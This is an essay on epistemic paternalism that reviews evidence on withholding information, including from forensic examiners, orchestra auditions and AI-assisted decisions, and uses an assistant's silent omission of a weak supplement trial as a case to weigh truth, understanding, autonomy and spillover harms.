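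Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people who see only one clue fill in the missing one in a biased way. If that also happens outside the laboratory, removing irrelevant details to sharpen people's judgment could make them overconfident.

Researchers have since found the dilution effect in moral judgment. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 participants, in which people judged both good and bad characters less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details. But there is no independent standard for how bad a fictional person is, so the details may have made these judgments worse, better or neither. The evidence on dilution is too mixed to support a general policy of withholding information.

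### Hiding case details from forensic examiners

Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, shoe marks or bullets and judge whether they came from the same source. They often know more about the case than the comparison requires. Over 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record, according to *Biased and Biasing*.

In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror and the fingerprint expert David Charlton gave examiners prints that they had already judged in earlier cases, without telling them so. This time, the researchers told them that the suspect had confessed or had a confirmed alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. That was four of 24 judgments by six examiners, so the figure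 is very uncertain. But by 2019, nine of eleven studies that gave practitioners or trainees details about the suspect or the crime had found that the details affected their conclusions.

A confession is relevant to whether the suspect left the print, so it may seem strange to call it irrelevant to the examiner. Bill Thompson explains the difference in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two prints, H the hypothesis that they share a source and A the alternative that they don't. A piece of context, CI, is irrelevant to the examiner's task if it changes neither of the two probabilities she has to estimate:

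p(E|H) = p(E|H, CI) and p(E|A) = p(E|A, CI)

It is relevant that the print came from a curved surface, because curved surfaces distort prints. A confession does not affect how the ridges look, so it is not relevant. It changes only how likely H was before anyone examined them.

Hiding the confession from the examiner prevents the court from counting it twice. Suppose the odds of guilt start out even, the confession should triple them, and a smudged print should double them. The correct odds are 6:1, an 86% probability of guilt. If the examiner knows about the confession and it influences her, she might report that the print multiplies the odds by six. Jurors who then add the confession themselves reach 18:1, or 95%. Under Lempert's suggested threshold of 91%, they would convict when the evidence does not justify it.

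*Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites Thompson's model in answer to critics who say that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. An examiner who knows of a true confession will report more correct matches, but in the model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant context leads examiners to accept weaker similarities as a match.

Shielding examiners therefore does withhold evidence, but it is an unusual case because the confession stays in the case file, where the people who decide on guilt can still use it. Some laboratories only delay the information. The examiner records what she sees in the crime scene print before receiving further details, so anyone can check whether she changed her mind and why.

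The theoretical case for shielding people from information is clearer than its effect on accuracy in practice. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave fingerprint experts and students different amounts of case information before they compared prints and shoe marks. Neither withholding the case information nor removing only the irrelevant parts had any effect. Context tends to matter most when a comparison is difficult, so shielding may help with smudged prints and make no difference with clear ones.

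### Auditions behind a screen

Starting in the 1970s, many American orchestras held auditions behind a screen so that the hiring committee could hear musicians but not see them. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000) used audition records to compare the same musicians with and without a screen. They estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

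The evidence is much weaker than the fame of that number suggests. Goldin and Rouse themselves reported large margins of error and a contrary result in semifinal rounds, where the screen seemed to hurt women. In the raw averages, women did worse in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse thought that screens had attracted a wider range of women, including less accomplished players, so they compared each musician's results in blind and open auditions. In 2019, the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that this comparison included few musicians and argued that the data did not support strong claims in either direction.

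Even a clear result would have shown only that the screen changed who advanced, because nobody measured whether the committees became better at recognizing good players. The main reasons for using screens are fairness and the fact that a musician's sex is not evidence of how well she plays, and neither depends on the 50% figure.

Hiding irrelevant facts can also backfire. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment in France with firms that volunteered to receive résumés without names. These firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. They had apparently been treating minority candidates relatively well, for instance by making allowances for weak points in a résumé, and couldn't do this without the names. In Croce's example, Kate was right to remove the names from Jerry's applications only if she was also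 right about his bias.

### Withholding an AI system's advice

People can give an AI system's prediction too much or too little weight, as they can with any other evidence. Designers can hide the prediction, delay it or show it only in some cases.

Police already face this choice when they use software that searches a database of faces or fingerprints, then scores and ranks the possible matches. In one experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers secretly shuffled the ranking before fingerprint examiners saw it. The examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared first and more often called it a match. Some examiners have therefore proposed hiding the scores and shuffling every list.

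Stewart and Kukucka tested the idea by showing 149 members of the public a photograph of a criminal and three candidates, each with a randomly assigned confidence score. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the criminal, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.2 for the lowest. But the scores had no effect on whom they identified, and the 110 people who picked someone split about evenly among the three candidates. Biographical details influenced identifications more, and people most often misidentified the candidate who was said to have a record of similar crimes.

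An experiment with random scores can show that a number influences people, but not that hiding a real score would help. A real score contains information about who is in the picture, so hiding it prevents some mistakes and causes others. Only an experiment with real scores can show which are more common.

Early experiments on delaying advice tried to stop people from accepting it without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to request the suggestion, wait for it or make their own choice first. These obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped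 them most, much as Ahlstrom-Vij would predict.

But delaying an AI's advice can make people less likely to follow it when it is good, even as it protects them from bad advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read x-rays with an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional opinion before seeing the system's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, apparently because they had become anchored to their first answer.

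*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, 2023) reports an experiment in which 180 radiologists assessed chest x-rays with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI prediction. Withholding the clinical history made their diagnoses less accurate. The AI predictions did not improve accuracy on average, although the AI diagnosed well by itself.

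The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also treated the two as independent although both came from the same image, so they in effect counted some of the same evidence twice. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. Under such a policy, radiologists would read some cases without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI would read others without a radiologist.

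*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. This is a reason to show a person the advice if she is going to make the decision anyway. But people with AI help did worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was better and to improve when the person was better.

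All of those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most used systems much weaker than current ones. More recent work gives little support for hiding or delaying advice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to work through difficult diagnoses with a language model that gave its opinion either before or after they gave theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored 75% with conventional resources, and the model alone scored 90%.

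Showing AI advice selectively has had mixed results. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) built a system that gave advice only when it predicted that the advice would help, and people made better decisions with it than when they always received advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an experiment on checking factual claims, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found little reason to withhold information. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, and they trusted their own judgment too much. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people, while showing them the AI's prediction.

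Like a binding hiring test, that policy restricts discretion but withholds no evidence. It also shows why results about teams are a poor argument for keeping information from an individual. A hospital or a fact-checking service wants accurate decisions and may not care who makes them. But a system that settles the easy questions without her doesn't help someone who is trying to understand her own illness.

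### A fixed question and a known restriction

In each of these experiments, researchers asked people to predict a grade, compare two prints or name a disease, and scored only that answer. Students who skipped the interview predicted grades better, but they presumably knew less about whether the other person was funny, lonely or thinking of changing his major. The researchers didn't ask about these things, so the results don't count that loss.

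Many of the people from whom these practices withhold information are also professionals who know it is being withheld. An orchestra's audition committee can see the screen. A fingerprint examiner whose laboratory withholds the case file knows the file exists and can ask for a detail if the comparison depends on it. Both have agreed to work this way, or at least have colleagues and managers they can raise objections with. The students and online volunteers in other experiments had less expertise, but their tasks were just as narrow and lasted only as long as the experiment.

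The user who asked about the herbal supplement has no fixed question and doesn't know that information is being withheld. If Sanborn and colleagues are right that people fill in missing evidence for themselves, knowing about the gap would at least give her a reason to ask what was left out.

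## True belief and the inquirer's own authority

Experiments on withholding information score people by how accurate their answers are. Suppose an AI assistant's omission leaves the user who asked about the herbal supplement with a more accurate belief than she would have had from reading about all six trials. It could still be wrong to withhold the information, because accuracy may not be all that makes someone better off as a believer, and making her better off may not justify interfering without her consent.

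### Truth and understanding

Veritists hold that only truth and the avoidance of error matter in the end. This view easily explains why people value careful reasoning, large trials and reliable thermometers, which all tend to lead to the truth. If reading tea leaves predicted the weather better than meteorology did, it would be hard to say what was epistemically better about meteorology. Veritism also gives someone who interferes with others' inquiry a single standard to apply, the accuracy of people's beliefs.

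Critics often object that veritists can't explain why knowledge is better than a lucky guess that turns out to be true. Pritchard illustrates the objection with two identical cups of coffee, only one of which came from a reliable machine. Nobody would value that cup more, since people want reliable machines only because they make good coffee. If reliable reasoning is likewise valuable only because it leads to true beliefs, it adds no value to a belief that is already true. Pritchard thinks veritists can accept that knowledge has no more epistemic value than a lucky true guess, because it may be better in some other way. For example, someone who knows the road may be less likely to turn back at the first unexpected bend than someone who guessed it correctly.

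But this reply raises a difficulty for epistemic paternalists, because something can be good by the standards of an activity without being good overall. A superb memory for engines makes someone a better trainspotter, but improving trainspotting gives nobody a reason to restrict people's freedom. If true belief is good only in this limited way, it can't justify restricting freedom either. Pritchard suggests that true belief is good overall, because promoting it seems to be at least some reason to do something. He expects many people to disagree, and even those who agree may think the reason is too weak to outweigh freedom.

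Pritchard thinks the case for understanding is stronger. A child whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned down their house knows the cause of the fire, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down until he grasps how faulty wiring can start a fire.

1. It is part of a good life to succeed through one's own ability at things that take considerable skill or involve overcoming a real obstacle.
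2. Understanding why something is so is always a success of this kind.
3. So understanding is part of a good life.

Knowledge often doesn't qualify, because people acquire much of it just by looking or listening. The second premise may be too strong. Dellsén's *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* mentions a counterexample in which you know that your friend has an early class to teach and that there is construction on his route, so it takes almost no effort to understand why he left home early. Still, the argument is plausible for harder subjects, such as why some medical trials are better evidence than others.

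If understanding matters as well as truth, an interferer may have to choose between them. Pritchard describes someone who hides a fact because it would make another person doubt her true beliefs, even though that person needs the fact to understand her situation. Similarly, reading about the sixth supplement trial might make the user doubt that the supplement does little. But if she worked out why a large effect in eighteen people without a placebo group is such weak evidence, she would be better able to judge the next remedy.

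### Better beliefs without better thinking

Fratantonio uses two examples to test whether interference can make someone a better inquirer. Peter is so afraid of spiders that he always believes there are none around, even when he can see their webs. His friend Jane dusts away the webs, so his evidence no longer counts against his belief. If she also removes the spiders, his belief becomes true. But he still believes it out of fear, and he would have believed it even if the webs were still there.

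Jenny bases her beliefs on evidence, but she trusts every book she reads, including fantasy novels, so she believes in unicorns. Her parents take away all but one of the fantasy books and leave her the history books. She happens to pick up a history book and learns that the Second World War ended in 1945. Many philosophers would deny that she knows this, because she could easily have picked up the fantasy book and believed something false. If her parents remove the last fantasy book too, it becomes plausible that she does know it.

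| Intervention | Is the belief true? | Does it rest on good evidence? | Is it knowledge? | Is the person a better inquirer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane removes the webs | No | No | No | No |
| Jane removes the webs and the spiders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jenny's parents leave one fantasy book | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Jenny's parents leave only history books | Yes | Yes | Plausibly | No |

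Jenny is still as gullible as she was at the beginning. Fratantonio argues that a gullible person can still have knowledge, since even a very careless thinker can know she has hands by looking at them. Teachers may therefore need one method to give students knowledge and another to improve their intellectual character, meaning lasting habits such as checking a source before believing it.

A veritist can explain part of what is wrong with Jenny's gullibility. She will believe many falsehoods as soon as she visits a library, so anyone who cares about true belief in the long run should care that she is gullible. If she never encounters another unreliable book, however, a veritist should say that her gullibility does no epistemic harm, whereas someone who values intellectual character for its own sake will say she is still missing something. A person who asks a reliable assistant about everything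 is in a similar position, but probably not for long, because she will also hear claims from advertisers and friends.

Fratantonio is more hopeful about nudges. The philosopher Daniella Meehan argues that nudges only mask bad intellectual habits, much as bubble wrap protects a vase without making it less fragile. Meehan also thinks nudges make people intellectually lazy, because abilities weaken when people stop using them. Fratantonio replies that if nudges can make people's habits worse, they may also be able to make them better, and that researchers haven't settled how long the effects last.

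This reply is a little hasty, because it is usually easier to lose a skill through disuse than to gain one without practice. Her better point is that some nudges prompt people to think. She cites the image of a fly in some urinals, which is meant to make men pay attention to their aim. An intellectual version might get students to ask themselves why they believe something. For example, an assistant could ask users how much they would trust a trial with no placebo group before it gives its conclusion. Fratantonio doesn't claim to have shown that such prompts work, but unlike Jane's dusting, they at least give the person some practice.

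### Well-being or knowledge for its own sake

Bullock asks why any epistemic improvement would be valuable enough to justify interference, and she argues that both available answers create problems for epistemic paternalists.

One answer is that better beliefs contribute to well-being, either by helping people get other things they need or by being part of a good life. On this view, epistemic paternalism is a branch of ordinary paternalism. Bullock compares it to "dental health" paternalism. Healthy teeth are good for people, but it would be absurd to say interference is justified only when it improves their teeth, because whatever makes teeth worth protecting also makes sleep and friendship worth protecting.

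If well-being is what counts, giving people less accurate beliefs will sometimes be justified. Bullock describes American officials who exaggerated the dangers of drugs, such as by claiming that marijuana turned people into crazed killers. A doctor might tell a patient that sugar pills are medicine because believing it eases her symptoms. Some research suggests that an inflated opinion of oneself protects against depression, so a paternalist might have reason to encourage one. Someone who values true belief only for the sake of well-being can oppose a lie that does more harm than good, as the drug propaganda may well have done. But if a lie makes people better off, she can't oppose it simply because it leaves them with false beliefs.

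Other epistemic paternalists hold that better beliefs are valuable whether or not they improve anyone's life. This gives them a reason to oppose beneficial lies, but they must explain how epistemic value can outweigh personal sovereignty. Bullock imagines someone who plays physics lectures to a sleeping person and has good reason to think she will absorb quantum mechanics. The sleeper has no interest in the subject, and knowing it won't affect her well-being. She would learn a great deal, but Bullock thinks the interference is clearly wrong, and that she would have grounds to complain even if she had wanted to learn physics.

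Jackson agrees about the sleeper, but she is much less sure that giving someone an unrequested book on quantum mechanics would be wrong. Her doubt suggests that the sleeper case seems wrong partly for reasons unrelated to inquiry. Using a person's sleeping brain without permission is a serious intrusion whether the recording teaches physics or plays music. A closer test of the value of knowledge would be a case where a friend secretly adds physics programs to someone's playlist. That still seems mildly wrong, but more important knowledge might outweigh the wrong.

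Bullock says that this side of the dilemma is "not a devastating objection". She wants paternalists to say how much weight epistemic value has, and why. They might combine the two answers by allowing interference only when it improves both a person's beliefs and her well-being, an idea close to Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition. Bullock objects that this would forbid ordinary paternalism whenever it doesn't improve people's beliefs. Paternalists could avoid that result by applying the double requirement only to interference with inquiry. A seat belt law would then not have to improve anyone's beliefs, but a doctor still could not lie to a patient for the sake of her health. Paternalists would still have to explain why inquiry deserves special treatment, perhaps by pointing out that people rely on doctors and teachers to tell them the truth.

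Pritchard also seeks a middle position, which he calls modest epistemic paternalism. It promotes understanding for its own sake, but partly because understanding belongs to a flourishing life. Bullock would probably count this as an appeal to well-being. Pritchard's view makes deception harder to justify, since a lie that damages someone's understanding takes away part of a good life. But if health and peace of mind are also parts of a good life, they could sometimes outweigh the loss.

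### Three meanings of autonomy

People often object that epistemic paternalism violates autonomy. Epistemic autonomy usually means conducting one's own inquiry and reaching conclusions by one's own judgment. That can mean self-reliance, which is refusing to take other people's word for things, or skill at thinking for oneself, which includes knowing when to trust someone else. Personal sovereignty, the right to refuse interference, is different from both. A patient who knows nothing about surgery and has to rely on her surgeon's judgment can still refuse the operation.

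Self-reliance is the least attractive of the three. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson describes a "Maverick" who insists on working everything out for himself. Matheson rightly considers the Maverick's intellectual life unhealthy. People depend on others for most of what they know about history, medicine and distant places. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2007 that preferring one's own conclusions can even be incoherent. Someone who does so when others seem at least as trustworthy implicitly treats herself as more reliable than they are, without reason to think so.

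In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) proposes replacing the ideal of intellectual autonomy with "intellectual interdependence", which means thinking with other people and deferring to them intelligently. He worries that praise for autonomy supports people on social media who tell others to "do your own research". Someone may need other people even to discover that a question has no known answer. For example, a person who wants to know whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe has to learn from experts that nobody knows yet.

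If self-reliance has little value, one common objection to epistemic paternalism fails. The supplement user loses little by depending on the assistant's judgment, since she chose to depend on it when she asked. Bullock accepts this, but she says defenders of epistemic paternalism have wrongly treated it as an answer to every objection about autonomy. It doesn't answer the objection that the user should decide whether anyone may screen her evidence. Levy also distinguishes self-reliance from the authority to decide, noting that the autonomy he criticizes may have nothing to do with the autonomy that matters in informed consent.

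### Why think for oneself?

Objections based on the skill of thinking for oneself also remain partly sound. Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, asks why a novice should ever work through a question when she could accept what experts say. Often she should just accept it. A hockey fan who hears a statistic about Wayne Gretzky on the radio would waste his time checking it against decades of box scores, and he would probably make mistakes in the count.

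Matheson's main answer is that thinking a question through can produce understanding. Dana, a logic student, believes that a certain rule never leads from true statements to false ones because her professor told her so. Her belief is already true and justified, but when she works through the rule herself, she grasps why it holds. Matheson quotes Zagzebski's explanation that "we can only get understanding on our own".

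Thinking for oneself also helps people respond to new evidence. In another of Matheson's examples, Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. He then learns that a certain group of studies was seriously flawed. Since he doesn't know which studies his source relied on, he can't tell whether to change his mind. The supplement user would face the same problem if a friend told her about a small trial with spectacular results. She wouldn't know whether the assistant had considered the trial and found it weak, or had missed it.

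Dellsén doubts that understanding requires people to evaluate evidence for themselves. To understand how quickly a disease spreads, a student has to grasp how the rate depends on the number of people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. She can learn this from a teacher without questioning whether the teacher is right. If Dellsén is right, an assistant could withhold a weak trial and still help the user understand a good deal, such as how the supplement is supposed to act on the brain. But it couldn't help the user understand why that trial was weak while hiding it.

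Dellsén argues that people should sometimes think for themselves mainly for the sake of others. When experts evaluate evidence independently, their agreement becomes a better guide to the truth for everyone who relies on it. Other philosophers dispute whether independence has this effect. If it does, hiding the sixth trial from a pharmacologist could harm people who later ask her for advice, even if it made her own belief more accurate. The argument gives much less reason to worry about hiding the trial from someone nobody consults about supplements.

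### Interfering to make someone more autonomous

Croce uses the distinction between a right and a skill to answer Bullock. He concedes that if personal sovereignty always comes first, epistemic paternalism is never justified. But he prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of autonomy as a condition that includes good judgment and the ability to choose rationally. Croce thinks people can have this condition to different degrees, so interference can increase it. He argues that an epistemic benefit can outweigh personal sovereignty when it makes the person more autonomous overall, even if it makes her less happy.

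In Croce's main example, Sarah grew up in a small community that blames the CIA for all sorts of crimes, and she has never heard any evidence against these theories. After moving to a city, she asks her friend Mary not to talk about the government or the CIA. Mary later learns about the community, invites Sarah to dinner and shows her evidence against the theories, along with articles about how such communities keep out other views. Croce thinks this is justified even if it strains Sarah's relationship with her family and leaves her miserable, because she is now in a better position to decide how to live. The physics lectures remain unjustified, since learning quantum mechanics doesn't help the sleeper direct her own life.

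Croce's test explains the cases of Peter and Jenny well and gives the right result, since their helpers improved their beliefs but not their judgment. It gives less support to Kate, who hid job applicants' names from her biased colleague Jerry. Jerry remains just as biased and learns nothing about his bias, so Kate hasn't made him more autonomous. Croce points out that she might still be justified because the applicants have a right to fair treatment, but then she is acting for their good rather than Jerry's.

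The reply's main weakness is that lacking a skill doesn't take away a right. Adults with poor judgment may still vote and refuse medical treatment, so Sarah's poor judgment about the CIA doesn't show that she has lost her claim to avoid the subject. Croce has to show that the improvement in her judgment outweighs that claim. His example makes this look easy because Mary's interference is mild. Sarah can change the subject, leave the articles unread or go home. If Mary had secretly altered Sarah's news feed for a year and achieved the same improvement, far fewer people would approve.

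It is also unclear whether Croce has shown what Bullock asked paternalists to show. In his account, greater autonomy justifies the interference, and true beliefs matter only as far as they contribute to autonomy. A critic could say that he has replaced well-being with another non-epistemic good that knowledge serves. Croce himself raises a different objection, that if Sarah's judgment was so poor, hers may be a soft case, which the dilemma was never meant to cover. He accepts this because the interference would still be justified. But almost everyone has false beliefs about some subject, so if that is enough to make an adult a soft case, personal sovereignty protects very few people.

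Croce's reply gives paternalists a reasonable test for mild interference. The assistant's silent omission would probably fail it, because the user learns nothing about how to judge trials, but an explanation she hadn't asked for might pass.

### Two users with the same belief

Suppose two users, Ruth and Nadia, ask the assistant about the herbal supplement. The assistant accurately describes the five larger trials to Ruth but doesn't mention the sixth. It tells Nadia about all six and briefly explains why the sixth is weak evidence. Both correctly conclude that the supplement probably does little, and they are equally confident. Ruth never wonders whether there were other trials, so she has no false belief about that.

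| What matters | How the two replies compare |
|---|---|
| True belief | They are equally good. |
| Knowledge | They are probably equally good, because Ruth's true belief rests on five decent trials. |
| Understanding | Nadia's is better, because she can see why the sixth trial proves little. |
| Intellectual character | Nadia's is better if she becomes more careful about other trials. |
| Well-being | They are equally good unless the two women later act differently. |
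| Autonomy as a skill | Only Nadia's could make her better at directing her own inquiry. |
| Personal sovereignty | Only Ruth has a complaint, because the assistant screened her evidence without her consent. |

A veritist who looks beyond this one answer might also prefer Nadia's reply, because if both women later see an advertisement citing the sixth trial, Ruth is more likely to change her mind and buy the supplement. But if Ruth never sees the advertisement, a veritist has no reason to think she lost anything.

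Ruth's complaint about sovereignty depends on what she agreed to, not on what she later believed. If she had told the assistant beforehand to leave out weak studies, the same reply would have taught her just as little, but she would have had no such complaint. And if Nadia had asked not to hear about weak studies, the fuller reply would have gone against her wishes even though it taught her more.

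## What an interferer must know about the inquirer

Ruth can complain that the assistant screened her evidence without her consent. Even someone who cares only whether her beliefs are accurate has a reason to object. What a person should conclude from a piece of evidence depends on what else she knows, and the assistant knows far more about sleep trials than about Ruth. Withholding the sixth trial may have led her to a false belief about something else, even if it left her with the right answer about the supplement.

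Joshi's *Science communication, paternalism and spillovers* (2025) develops this objection from an old argument against ordinary paternalism. John Stuart Mill held that people's tastes and circumstances differ so much that legislators rarely know what is good for each of them. Joshi argues that people's evidence differs too. They have read different things and talked to different people, so it is hard for anyone else to tell what a new fact would give them reason to believe.

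### Mustard, Peacock and the missing sighting

In Joshi's example, Mustard has good evidence that Wadsworth killed Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon, he has no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Two other facts point to Scarlett. She and Green had been through a bitter divorce, and a witness saw her leaving the mansion on the evening he died. The evidence as a whole still points to Wadsworth, who did kill Green.

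1. Mustard wants Peacock to reach the same true conclusion. He knows she has heard about the divorce, and he expects her to make too much of it.
2. He tells her about the fingerprints, the motive and the missing alibi, but not that the witness saw Scarlett.
3. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth killed Green.
4. Peacock also knows two things that Mustard doesn't. Scarlett works in insurance, and she has large gambling debts to pay off soon.
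5. Neither fact proves much by itself. Combined with the sighting, they strongly suggest that Scarlett was in on Wadsworth's fraud, as she was.
6. Peacock never hears about the sighting, so she never works this out.

Peacock's loss is an epistemic spillover, an unintended effect on her beliefs about another question. Mustard improved her belief about the murder but caused her to lose a true belief about the fraud. Economists use "spillover" for the effects of a trade on third parties, such as pollution from a factory. Joshi's spillovers first affect the person the interferer meant to help, though they can spread when she talks to others.

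Some invented numbers show why Mustard overlooks the problem. Suppose the sighting makes the odds that Scarlett joined the fraud eight times higher. Mustard has no reason to suspect her, so he starts at odds of 1:100, or about 1%, and ends at about 7%. Peacock knows about the job and the debts, so she would start at odds of 1:4, or 20%, and end at 67%. Mustard sees the sighting as irrelevant to the fraud, and he can't tell how much it would matter to Peacock without knowing her starting odds.

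Whether Peacock ends up better off depends on how badly she would have misread the sighting.

| If Peacock had heard about the sighting | Effect of withholding it on her belief about the murder | Effect on her belief about the fraud | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would have weighed it correctly | None worth having | She misses a truth | Worse |
| She would have become too unsure about Wadsworth | A modest gain | She misses a truth | Probably worse |
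| She would have decided that Scarlett was the killer | A truth replaces a falsehood | She misses a truth | Depends on which question matters more |

### Two requirements

Joshi argues that an interferer needs expertise on the question he is trying to influence, and on any other question the evidence may affect, to avoid harmful spillovers. He also needs an adequate grasp of the inquirer's total evidence. Goldman's condition that the controller be an expert covers only part of this, since Mustard could be a brilliant detective and still not know about Scarlett's debts.

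The same fact can even support opposite conclusions for two people. A lit window suggests to most passersby that the neighbors are home, but a friend who knows they leave a lamp on only when they travel will conclude that they are away.

Research on politics suggests that people are often wrong about what others think. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that Democrats and Republicans both value democratic principles but underestimate how much the other party does. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* describes an earlier finding that people consider those who share their views more knowledgeable than those who don't. According to Joshi, the people most involved in politics and persuasion tend to misjudge their opponents most, and they may also be the most eager to interfere.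 But these studies mainly concern attitudes, in a setting where hostility distorts judgment. A pharmacist, by contrast, may have quite a good idea of what her customers know about sleeping pills.

If an interferer misjudges what people know, he may mistake good reasoning for bad. Davies, in *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*, compares two explanations of why people's answers to some scientific questions match their politics. One is that people process evidence in whatever way protects the answer they already have. The other is that they start from different background beliefs, which make different answers reasonable. If the second explanation is right, hiding evidence from people who seem biased would not correct a flaw in their reasoning, because the disagreement comes from their background beliefs.

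### Keeping the effects within one field

Expertise is narrow, while practical questions usually draw on several fields. A climate scientist can say whether human activity is warming the planet, but deciding what to do about it also requires economics and other social sciences. Withholding evidence to correct a belief in one field can therefore distort beliefs in another, which Joshi calls the problem of containment.

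Joshi imagines a campaign aimed at a conservative who suspects that climate activism is an excuse for more regulation. The campaign tells her about green jobs, innovation and exports. She comes to accept that humans are changing the climate, but she also comes to believe that climate policy will cost little or nothing, which Joshi supposes is false. Emphasizing jobs isn't necessarily interference, but it becomes interference if the campaign suppresses information about the costs so that she can't easily find it.

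An expert who stays within her own field can't foresee such effects. If she tries to predict them, she has to make judgments in fields she doesn't know well, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls "epistemic trespassing". Joshi's example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who claimed that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer, which the evidence did not support.

Broader expertise may not make people better suited to the job. Joshi cites Philip Tetlock's research, in which experts on geopolitics predicted events no better than lay people did, and the best forecasters were tentative and open to correction. Those confident enough to interfere may therefore be among the least qualified. A panel from several fields would do better than one specialist, but its organizers would have to guess in advance which fields the withheld evidence affects.

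Joshi suggests that the Covid-19 pandemic may be a real example. Experts who were less than transparent in 2020 may have helped people recognize that the disease was serious, but also led them to think that long closures of elementary schools were justified. He cites Graso and colleagues (2022), who found that people with more faith in Covid-19 science were more authoritarian about measures against the pandemic. This correlation can't show that the experts' messages caused either attitude, and Joshi acknowledges that other interpretations are plausible.

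New evidence makes containment harder still. Joshi (2024) argues in *The Censor's Burden* that someone who suppresses evidence must be justified in believing that nothing discovered later could seriously challenge the claim he is protecting. Suppose a large trial next year finds that the herbal supplement helps people over seventy. If the eighteen people in the sixth trial were all over seventy, that earlier trial would look more interesting, but users who had never heard of it couldn't connect the two.

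### Are spillovers usually bad?

Spillovers can also be good. By saying nothing about the sighting, Mustard might have prevented Peacock from wrongly concluding that Scarlett and Green had reconciled. If good and bad spillovers were equally common and important, they would provide no general reason against interfering.

Joshi expects the bad ones to predominate because people usually judge correctly what new evidence supports. They can tell that wet streets suggest rain and that someone who is crying is upset. The case for paternalism assumes that people misread some evidence on some questions. But if they read most evidence well, removing a piece of it will tend to make their other beliefs worse.

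Experiments support only part of this claim. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Joshi's everyday examples involve fairly strong evidence. As the model of Goldman's argument showed, people who underrate such evidence still do better with it, but they may do better without weak evidence that they exaggerate. If a fact is only weakly relevant to every other question, withholding it may prevent as many errors as it causes.

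But a fact that is weak evidence on one question can be strong evidence on another. The sighting was weak evidence about who killed Green but, for Peacock, strong evidence about the fraud. An interferer who selects evidence because it is weak on his own question has not checked how strong it is on others. The finding by Augenblick and colleagues therefore makes Joshi's worry more specific. The harmful spillovers are those in which the withheld item would have been strong evidence about something else.

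Joshi also gives a moral reason to take bad spillovers more seriously than good ones. If someone paints a beautiful mural and the chemicals she uses pollute a lake, the mural doesn't cancel her responsibility for the pollution. Similarly, if the police convict the innocent Mrs. White because Peacock had no suspicions about Scarlett to report, Mustard seems partly responsible, however much he improved Peacock's belief about the murder. But a speaker who passes on evidence she expects her listener to misread may also share responsibility for the consequences, so this reason does not always favor disclosure.

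### Questions that change as the inquirer learns

In Joshi's example, Mustard at least knows which question he wants Peacock to answer correctly. But Simpson argues that an inquirer's own question often changes as she learns. The library visitor who came for books on the Vietnam War may become interested in Cold War politics, the battles her father fought in, or French colonial architecture. The man who hid the unreliable book knew only her first question, and the book might have been a good starting point for a later one.

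Even an interferer who cares only about epistemic goods must know what the inquirer will be interested in. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both hold that how much a true belief benefits someone depends on her interest in the question, so an interferer who can't predict the inquirer's interests can't tell what would count as success. The same assumption limits Joshi's objection, since a spillover does a person little harm if it affects a question she will never care about.

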